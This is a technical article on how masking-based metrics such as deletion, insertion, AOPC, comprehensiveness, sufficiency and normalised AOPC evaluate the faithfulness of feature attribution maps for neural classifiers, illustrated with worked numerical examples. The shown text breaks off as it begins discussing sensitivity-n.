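# Evaluation metrics for feature attribution methods in neural classifiers

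## What attribution maps claim, and how masking tests them

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, or film reviews by whether they are favourable. It learns from labelled examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote, so a person cannot tell from its millions of parameters why it classified a particular photograph as "dog". Feature attribution methods partly address this problem by scoring each part of a given input for how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from methods that credit a prediction to training examples or to components inside the network.

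An attribution map is a list of scores for parts of the input, called features, which may be pixels, image patches, word tokens, table columns or the cells of a spectrogram. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them can give quite different maps for the same prediction. Researchers have therefore devised metrics to tell good maps from bad ones, and most of these metrics involve hiding part of the input and seeing what changes.

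### What a classifier computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants (the biases), and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the activations of a hidden layer for a given input are the internal representation of that input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studied an eight-layer image classifier whose first layer turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 96 grids of activations, one for each small visual pattern. These grids are called feature maps, though "feature" has a different meaning here than it does above. Zeiler and Fergus found feature maps in the fourth layer that respond to dog faces and birds' legs, and one in the fifth layer that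 responds to the grass behind the objects.

The last layer produces a raw score for every class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into output probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. If the second logit falls to −1 and the first stays at 2, that probability rises to 0.95. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for this reason when they generated images to typify a class.

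The arithmetic is easier to check on a far smaller classifier with two features, weights (3, 1) and no bias. Its logit for the class of interest is $3x_1 + x_2$, which equals 5 on the input (1, 2).

### How the methods arrive at their scores

For a linear classifier like that one, the size of a weight is a natural measure of importance. Simonyan and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks, which are almost linear within a small enough neighbourhood of any one input. There the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each feature changes, takes the place of the weights. Gradient saliency scores each feature by the absolute value of its gradient, which is how far the logit would move per unit of change in that feature. On the small classifier this gives (3, 1). Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value and gives (3, 2), which is how much of the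 5 each feature contributes.

Gradients at a single point can mislead, because an output may have levelled off there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$ but has a gradient of only 0.034 when it gets there. Saliency would rate the one feature that matters as almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

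$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, here the full 0.993. SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in gradient maps of images, by averaging the saliency maps of many copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM works further up the network. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map of the last convolutional layer, uses the averages as weights to add the feature maps together, and sets negative values to zero. Stretched to the size of the photograph, the result is a coarse map of regions.

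Other methods need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the class score drops. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. RISE hides many random regions at once and scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. Shapley-based methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They credit each feature with the average change in output it causes when features are added in random order. An exact calculation needs a value for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP work from samples.

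When zero represents an absent feature, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all return (3, 2) on the small classifier. RISE returns (4, 3.5) if it hides each feature half the time.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That much agreement depends on the classifier being linear. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the reference (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the reference (1, 0). Occlusion with zeros gives (1, 1), which sums to twice the output. All three calculations are correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives. So there is no single true attribution to score the maps against even when we can read the whole function, which we cannot do with a deep network.

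People can judge an attribution map's plausibility, which is how right it looks to them regardless of what the classifier does, but not its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the classifier does with the input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still use essentially the same definition of faithfulness.

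Suppose that nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands in a meadow, and the resulting classifier relies on the grass. One attribution map highlights the meadow and another highlights the cow. The meadow map is faithful because it shows what the classifier uses, and only this map would help the classifier's owner anticipate errors on cows in other settings, such as beaches. Most viewers would prefer the cow map because it is plausible, even though it is wrong, and a metric that compares maps with hand-drawn outlines of the animal would also score it higher. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) states that comparison with human annotations measures only plausibility.

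An attribution map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a map is, for which model and on which inputs.

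### The masking test

Researchers cannot directly observe a classifier's decision process, so they have to measure faithfulness by proxy, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. The usual proxy starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a heat map amounts to a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. If that claim is correct, erasing the parts with the highest scores should change the decision, while erasing those with the lowest scores should not. In the cow example, covering the grass would lower the probability of "cow" and covering the animal would barely affect it, which decides between the two maps without relying on anyone's opinion about what a cow looks like.

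Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs to find out whether their network was recognising objects or only their surroundings. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball remained in view. The top answer was still "pomeranian" for most other positions of the square.

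Later tests differ in many details, but one procedure underlies them.

1. Rank or weight the features. Some tests use only the order of the scores, and these cannot tell a map of (3, 2) from a map of (3, 1). Others use the values.
2. Choose what to remove: one feature, a growing share from the top of the ranking, or everything except the top. The mask is the record of which features go and which stay.
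3. Choose a replacement value. An image classifier expects a full grid of pixels, so something has to fill the hole, whether black, the mean colour, a blur, noise or generated content.
4. Run the classifier on the masked input. The tester follows the class that the classifier originally predicted, even if another class has since overtaken it.
5. Summarise the change, as a single difference, an area under a curve or a correlation, and usually average it over many inputs.

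The replacement value used in the third step can reverse the order of importance, as the small classifier shows. With a replacement value of 0, removing the first feature lowers the logit from 5 to 2 and removing the second lowers it to 3, so the first feature ranks higher. With a replacement value of 1, removing the first feature changes nothing, since its value was already 1, and removing the second lowers the logit to 4, so the second feature ranks higher.

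Much of this scheme also describes attribution methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including Occlusion and RISE, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise the effect. A masking test that uses the same replacement value as the method under test therefore partly checks the method against its own procedure. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that trains directly on two masking metrics, the deletion and insertion scores, which track the class probability as features are removed from the input or restored to it in order of importance.

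The second step also assumes that features contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg note this assumption in tests of this kind without endorsing it. For example, a classifier that outputs the larger of two features gives 1 at the input (1, 1). Replacing either feature with zero leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes features one at a time would score both as irrelevant, even though replacing both lowers the output to 0. Removing features in groups catches this case, but there are far too many groups to try them all.

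### What to measure under the mask

Most tests record the output probability, and some record the logit, to check whether the features that the map ranks highly control the prediction. This choice affects the result. If the small classifier has one other class, with a logit fixed at 0, removing only the first feature lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.881, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.953. The first drop is nearly 3 times the second when measured in probability, but only 1.5 times when measured in logits.

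A tester can also compare a hidden layer's activations for the masked and original inputs, instead of the outputs, to learn whether the classifier is still reaching its answer in the same way. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) distinguish output faithfulness from internal faithfulness. They worry that a masked image may recover the original prediction through hidden activations that played no part in it the first time. Zeiler and Fergus had recorded both kinds of evidence in their grey-square tests, and the two did not always agree. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. They attributed a similar mismatch in another picture to the classifier's use of several feature maps at once.

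A third option is to rebuild the input. A generative model fills in the removed part from whatever the mask keeps, and the tester examines the completed input to see whether the kept features hold enough information to restore what mattered. If a completion based only on the highlighted patches shows the same animal, the patches contained the evidence. However, the generator also uses patterns learned in training, so some of what it restores may depend little on the patches.

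### Distribution shift

A classifier will return a probability for a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out, even though it may have seen nothing similar in training. Distribution shift, the difference between masked inputs and the training data, can change the output by itself. A fall in probability after masking may therefore mean that the classifier has lost evidence it was using, or that it is responding to an unfamiliar kind of input. In Sarpong and Commey's product example, if the two features are always equal in the real data, the masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are impossible cases, and training has not established what the output should be for them.

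The problem also affects text classifiers. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) examined these models' embeddings, the internal vectors that represent a text, and found that removing words produces inputs unlike ordinary text. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), the ranking of attribution methods on an off-the-shelf language model depended on how words were replaced, probably for the same reason.

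One response is to make familiarity with masks part of the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training covered interventions of that family. For a masking test, the training data must therefore include masked inputs. The network of Simonyan and colleagues would partly meet this training condition, since they zeroed out random parts of their training images. Zeiler and Fergus mention only crops and flips, so their grey square was probably new to the network, and some of the fall in the "pomeranian" score may be due to the square itself. The square is unlikely to account for the whole fall, because placing it over most other parts of the picture left the label unchanged.

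## Masking features and measuring the output probability

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over the whole picture, so their results did not depend on any attribution map. To test a particular map, researchers use its ranking to choose which features to remove, then record the class probability. Some tests remove the highly ranked features and others remove everything else, and the two kinds of test can put the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

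### Removing features in order of importance

Bach and colleagues introduced the basic test in 2015 and called it pixel flipping. The tester changes the value of the pixel with the highest attribution score, runs the classifier, and repeats this down the ranking. If the attribution map is faithful, the class should lose most of its predicted probability within the first few steps.

One pixel makes little difference to a large photograph. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the procedure to regions, which in their main experiments were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Let $r_1$ be the region with the highest score, $r_2$ the next, and $g$ the operation that overwrites a region with random values. The sequence of images is then

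$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$$

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the classifier's score $f$ along this sequence:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

where $L$ is the number of regions removed and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher AOPC is better. The regions need not be squares: *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) uses the same formula for the segments into which a program divides a photograph.

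Suppose a classifier gives an intact image a probability of 0.95, and a tester removes the image in thirds, in the order set by an attribution map. The probabilities are 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 with map A, and 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 with map B. Both sequences end at 0.10 because the whole image has been removed by then, so they differ only because of the order of removal. The drops in probability for map A are 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, which give an AOPC of 0.463. The AOPC for map B is 0.338.

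Samek and colleagues called this order "most relevant first", and they also ran the procedure backwards. With the least relevant regions going first, the class score should hold steady for a long time and collapse only near the end. They then measured the area between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) \Big\rangle$$

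where LeRF and MoRF abbreviate least and most relevant first. Samek and colleagues were candid about what this area depends on. Besides the quality of the map, it reflects the quality of the classifier's scoring function, and how well the replacement step removes information without adding spurious structure of its own. A poor result is therefore not always the fault of the map.

### Deletion and insertion

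*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the version that most papers on image classifiers now use, along with the attribution method of the same name. The test was designed to need no human judgement. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, and lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are added back to an empty image in the same order, and higher is better. In one of the paper's examples, hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the predicted class.

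Zhang and McMillan write the two scores as averages over a set $Q$ of masked fractions:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P(x \otimes u_q), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P(x \otimes l_q)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the class, $u_q$ is the top-ranked fraction $q$ of the pixels, $l_q$ is the bottom-ranked fraction $q$, and $x \otimes S$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced.

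Other papers use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them. Each strip in the example is one third of the image wide, so the deletion score of map A is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.95+0.60}{2} + \frac{0.60+0.30}{2} + \frac{0.30+0.10}{2}\right) = 0.475$$

and the same calculation for map B gives 0.642. Map A is better, as it was on AOPC. A plain average of the four readings would have given 0.488 and 0.613. The order of the maps is the same, but the gap between them shrinks by a quarter, so scores from papers with different rules or step sizes should not go into one table.

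Insertion and least-relevant-first removal produce the same masked images in opposite order if they use the same replacement value. For example, restoring only the most relevant third of the pixels gives the same image as removing the least relevant two thirds. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports only the most- and least-relevant-first curves for this reason. The equivalence does not hold for the original deletion and insertion tests because, according to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

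A test's name does not always identify its procedure either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the classifier's output. The paper's "pixel deletion" test removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better, and stops at 90%. The paper adds an insertion test as a complement, with the same replacement value. The two tests rank ten attribution methods in almost the same order on one of the paper's networks, but this agreement adds little evidence because the tests use nearly the same masked images.

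### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2020 that require no curve. They start from a rationale $R$, a set of words that supposedly explains the prediction, and compare two probabilities with that of the full text. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

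where $s$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale and $x^R$ is the rationale alone. Take a film review that a classifier rates unfavourable with a probability of 0.90, and a map whose top word is "tedious". If the probability falls to 0.35 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the word alone gets 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency, despite its name, is good when it is low, because it measures what the classifier loses when the rest of the text goes.

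An attribution map scores every word, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, avoid the decision by averaging over every possible number of removed words:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

In this version, comprehensiveness masks words from the highest score down, and sufficiency masks them from the lowest score up. The AOPC leaves out the starting point, where the drop in probability is zero by definition. Map A would therefore score 0.617 instead of 0.463, even though the map and the classifier are the same.

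### Why removal and retention tests conflict

Deletion and comprehensiveness measure how far the classifier's output probability falls when the highlighted features are removed. Insertion and sufficiency measure how high the probability is when the input contains those features and little else. Whether a good map can do well on both kinds of metric depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different features.

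Suppose a classifier with two features gives a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is. Both are present, and the map highlights only one. Keeping only that feature leaves the probability at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result. Removing it also leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other feature is still present, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result. If the classifier instead gives 0.9 only when both features are present, and 0.1 otherwise, the probability falls to 0.1 whether the highlighted feature is removed or kept alone. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are then both 0.8, the best possible score for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

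Highlighting both features would get a perfect result on all these tests. A rationale can do this, but a ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other, so the curve includes the point where only one feature is present. For the either-or classifier, both possible rankings score 0.7 on deletion and on insertion. For the classifier that needs both features, both rankings score 0.3 on each. The classifier that needs both features therefore does better on deletion, and the either-or classifier does better on insertion, regardless of the attribution method.

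Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank two maps of equal length differently for the same classifier. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a score over four features in which restoring a feature never lowers the output. When the score is rescaled to a probability, the full input gets 1. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 0.35, while keeping 3 and 4 gives 0.30, so a map that highlights 2 and 3 scores better on sufficiency. Removing 2 and 3 leaves 0.25, while removing 3 and 4 leaves 0.05, so a map that highlights 3 and 4 scores better on comprehensiveness.

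Photographs with several instances of the same object are natural either-or cases. Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen of them, such as a basket of strawberries and a row of monitors. SEAMS tends to highlight only one or a few instances, since these are enough to preserve the prediction, while DAVE, a gradient-based method, highlights all of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard the narrower map as the correct answer to the question they designed SEAMS to address. It is correct by the standard of a retention test, but it should do badly on a removal test, because the remaining strawberries would keep the probability of "strawberry" high after the highlighted one was removed.

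Their results on ordinary photographs show the same kind of conflict. On a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), keeping the top 10% of pixels ranked by SEAMS left the target class with an average probability of 74.2%, against 26.0% for LeGrad, another attribution method. When they removed pixels from the top of the ranking, the area under the curve was 39.7 for SEAMS and 23.2 for LeGrad, where lower is better. LeGrad was among the worst methods on the first test and joint best on the second. Both tests filled the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring pixels, so the replacement value cannot explain the reversal. Most of these images presumably do not show a heap of identical objects, but a single animal also offers redundant evidence, since either its face or its coat may be enough to classify it.

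Zhang and McMillan report a larger reversal for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM's insertion score, where higher is better, is more than three times that of Integrated Gradients (0.563 versus 0.154). Its deletion score, where lower is better, is also about twice as high (0.139 versus 0.065), so Integrated Gradients ranks above it on that metric.

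The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM upsamples its ResNet50 map from a 7 by 7 grid, so its top-ranked pixels form a solid patch, and restoring them soon produces something recognisable. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel separately, and its top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image. Removing them damages texture and outlines everywhere, while restoring them produces scattered dots. The low deletion score of Integrated Gradients may therefore come partly from this damage rather than from the loss of pixels that the network particularly relied on.

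Other work supports this reading. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the resolution of a single attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that finer grids improved deletion scores, while coarser grids improved insertion scores. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on networks that assign a class to every pixel. Broad maps scored better on insertion, and a method related to Grad-CAM did best. A method that hides grid cells one by one did best on deletion, the test closest to its own procedure.

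*Making Sense of Dependence* argues that deletion should take priority because it starts from the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. Both curves cover the full range between the photograph and the blank, so the argument depends on where the decisive readings fall. A good map makes the deletion curve drop while most of the picture is intact, and makes the insertion curve rise while most of it is missing. The classifier's behaviour on a nearly complete photograph is better evidence of how it treats complete ones than its behaviour on a mostly blank one. But the either-or case is a reason not to rely on deletion alone, since a map can highlight evidence that the classifier uses without improving its deletion score.

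Some papers report the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is the same idea as the area between Samek and colleagues' two curves. For the ResNet50 results, this difference is 0.424 for Grad-CAM and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Insertion largely determines this result, because the two methods differ by 0.409 on insertion and only 0.074 on deletion. Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting only the difference.

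### What a ranking leaves out

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use attribution scores only to rank features. Gomez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that the score values therefore have no effect on the result. A map that scores three regions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets the same deletion score as one that scores them 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01. Someone looking at the two maps would draw different conclusions about the middle region, and at most one can be right.

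Any transformation that preserves the order of the attribution scores also leaves the deletion score unchanged. Squaring a set of positive attribution scores makes a diffuse heat map look sharply focused, and taking square roots does the opposite. A developer could therefore choose either just for its appearance. Gomez and colleagues conclude that deletion and insertion are insufficient by themselves, and they propose additional metrics for the sparsity of a map and the calibration of its values.

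Ties cause a smaller problem. Some methods give every pixel in a block the same score, so the order in which those pixels are removed depends on the sorting routine. The tester can avoid this by removing the whole block at once.

### Effects of the softmax function

The curves usually track an output probability, which is not proportional to the evidence for the class. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the predicted class a logit lead of 8, and two features contribute 4 each to that lead. Removing one feature lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.982, and removing the other then lowers it to 0.5. The features contribute equally, but the first removal lowers the probability by 0.018 and the second by 0.482, whichever feature is removed first. Because softmax saturates, the probability of a very confident prediction hardly changes until much of the evidence has been removed. The first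 steps of a deletion curve, where the ranking should matter most, may therefore show almost no change. An average over many images mostly reflects the predictions that were less confident to begin with.

The softmax probability of a class also depends on evidence about other classes. Trędowicz and colleagues describe a photograph of a sundae to which a vision transformer assigns a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". If covering the chocolate removed all support for "chocolate sauce" and left every other logit unchanged, the probability of "ice cream" would rise to 0.47 / 0.56, or 0.84. In a least-relevant-first test, this rise would improve the score of a map that ranked the chocolate last.

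Something like this happened in their experiments. Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and removing these first raises the probability above its starting level. Over the range from 10% to 90% of pixels removed, Integrated Gradients scored higher than SEAMS on both networks, narrowly on one (85.6 against 85.1) and more clearly on the other (83.1 against 80.2). With only the top 10% of pixels kept, its probability on the second network was much lower, at 51.0% against 74.2% for SEAMS. Both results on that network come from retention tests with the same replacement method, and only the range differs. The gain from removing counter-evidence is misleading if the map should locate the ice cream, but legitimate if it should account for the probability of 0.47.

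A tester can follow the logit instead, which avoids both effects. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the pixel-flipping scores for a vision transformer lie between 6.4 and 8.5, which is far too high for areas under a probability curve. These scores cover only the first 5% or 20% of the flips, so they concentrate on the top of the ranking. However, a fall in one logit does not show that the prediction has become less secure, because adding the same amount to the logit of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the logits of the predicted class and its nearest rival is a reasonable compromise when the question is why the classifier chose one over the other.

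### Average drop and average increase

Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced two further measures in 2018, in *Grad-CAM++*, which do use the score values. They scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the image by it, so that a pixel with a score of 1 stays as it was, a pixel with 0.5 loses half its brightness and a pixel with 0 turns black. If $Y_i$ is the probability of the class for image $i$ and $O_i$ is its probability for the multiplied image, then

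$$\mathrm{Average\ drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

and average increase is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is greater than $Y_i$. Low drop and high increase are good. Both are retention tests, made in a single step.

For example, three images might have probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90, which become 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45 after the images are multiplied by their masks. The relative drops are 25%, 0% and 50%, so the average drop is 25%. The probability rose for one of the three images, so the average increase is 33%.

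A useless map could give every pixel a score of 1 except for one pixel in a corner. The multiplied images would then be almost identical to the originals, and the probabilities might be 0.799, 0.501 and 0.901. This map scores better than the previous one on both measures, with the average drop falling to 0.04% and the average increase rising to 67%. The average increase is so high because a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.5.

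Zhang, Torres and colleagues addressed the flaw in 2024, in *Opti-CAM*. They replaced average increase with average gain, which takes the size of each gain into account:

$$\mathrm{Average\ gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

In the example, the original map has an average gain of 3.3% and the useless map has 0.4%. The useless map still gets a nearly perfect average drop, so average drop is informative only alongside average gain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) cites this criticism as the reason for reporting neither of the original measures. It uses deletion and insertion instead, along with measures of how well a map locates the object.

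### Comparing scores across classifiers

All the scores so far depend on the classifier as well as the attribution map. This does little harm when researchers compare attribution methods on one classifier, but it matters a great deal when they claim that one classifier is more explainable than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that had compared AOPC scores between classifiers in this way.

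They demonstrate the problem with two linear classifiers, each with four features that all equal 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ output 1, and when zero represents an absent feature, the products of weight and value are the correct attributions for both. Removing features from $f_1$ in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. Both attribution maps are correct, but $f_2$ gets better scores because it puts most of its weight on one feature.

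Interactions between features have an even stronger effect. Edin and colleagues also compare two classifiers that are built from the either-or and both-needed cases:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

Over all possible rankings, AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for $f_3$ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for $f_4$, so even the worst ranking for $f_4$ has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for $f_3$.

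Normalised AOPC places each score within the range that is possible for that classifier and that input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose the maps for $f_1$ and $f_2$ each swap the two most important features but are otherwise correct. Comprehensiveness is then 0.725 for $f_1$ and 0.775 for $f_2$, which still favours $f_2$. The normalised scores are 0.90 and 0.77, which favour $f_1$, because the mistake is more serious for $f_2$, whose top two features differ far more in weight.

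The two limits are hard to find. The exact method of Edin and colleagues calculates AOPC for every ordering of the features, and a text of 12 words has 479 million orderings. The output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed, so 4,096 runs of the classifier would in principle be enough for 12 words. But that number doubles with each additional word.

For longer texts they use beam search. The search starts with an empty ordering. At each step it extends every ordering it has kept by each remaining feature, then keeps the $B$ partial orderings with the highest total fall so far, until all the features are in place. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. To choose $B$, they start from 1 and double it until the limits stay the same for two rounds in a row.

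A beam that is too narrow can give a badly wrong limit. For $f_3$, no single removal changes the output at the first step, so a beam of one chooses the first feature arbitrarily. If it starts with $x_3$, it removes $x_4$ next and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of the true 0.60. A perfect map would then get a normalised score of 3.7, although the maximum should be 1.

Edin and colleagues applied the method to twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets of reviews, news items and sentence pairs. The limits also differed widely in practice. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues then compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation,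 which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
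| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of models considerably in several cases. A correlation of 0.25 between the rankings before and after normalisation means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. The ranking of attribution methods within a model changed much less. Edin and colleagues consider ordinary AOPC adequate for comparing those methods, but say they tested too few models and tasks to be sure. Normalisation had a stronger effect on short texts. They suspect that most words in long texts are irrelevant to the prediction, and that removing so many irrelevant words brings the scores and their limits closer together.

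Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model may combine words in ways that violate assumptions of current attribution methods, such as feature independence. They have not confirmed this by examining the model's internal workings.

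The beam search takes much more computing time than ordinary AOPC. For a text with $N$ features, AOPC needs $N$ runs of the classifier, and the beam search needs about $BN^2$, where $B$ is the beam size. With $B = 5$, which was enough for four of the five datasets, a text of 100 features takes 50,000 runs. This took about a minute on an A100 GPU for BERT, which is small by current standards at 110 million parameters. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. The AG-News models needed a beam size of 1,000 even though the news items are short, possibly because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed. The limits do not depend on the attribution map, however, so a researcher can compute them once for a set of texts and reuse them for every attribution method tested on the same model.

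## Comparing attribution values with measured output changes

Normalised AOPC, deletion and comprehensiveness each give the same score to gradient times input (3, 2) and the plain gradient (3, 1) on the small classifier with weights (3, 1) and input (1, 2), because both maps rank the first feature higher. But if an attribution of 2 represents a feature's contribution to the logit, removing that feature should lower the logit by 2, which a tester can check.

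### Sensitivity-n and related correlations

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this check into a property called sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, their scores add up to the fall in output when the tester removes them:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

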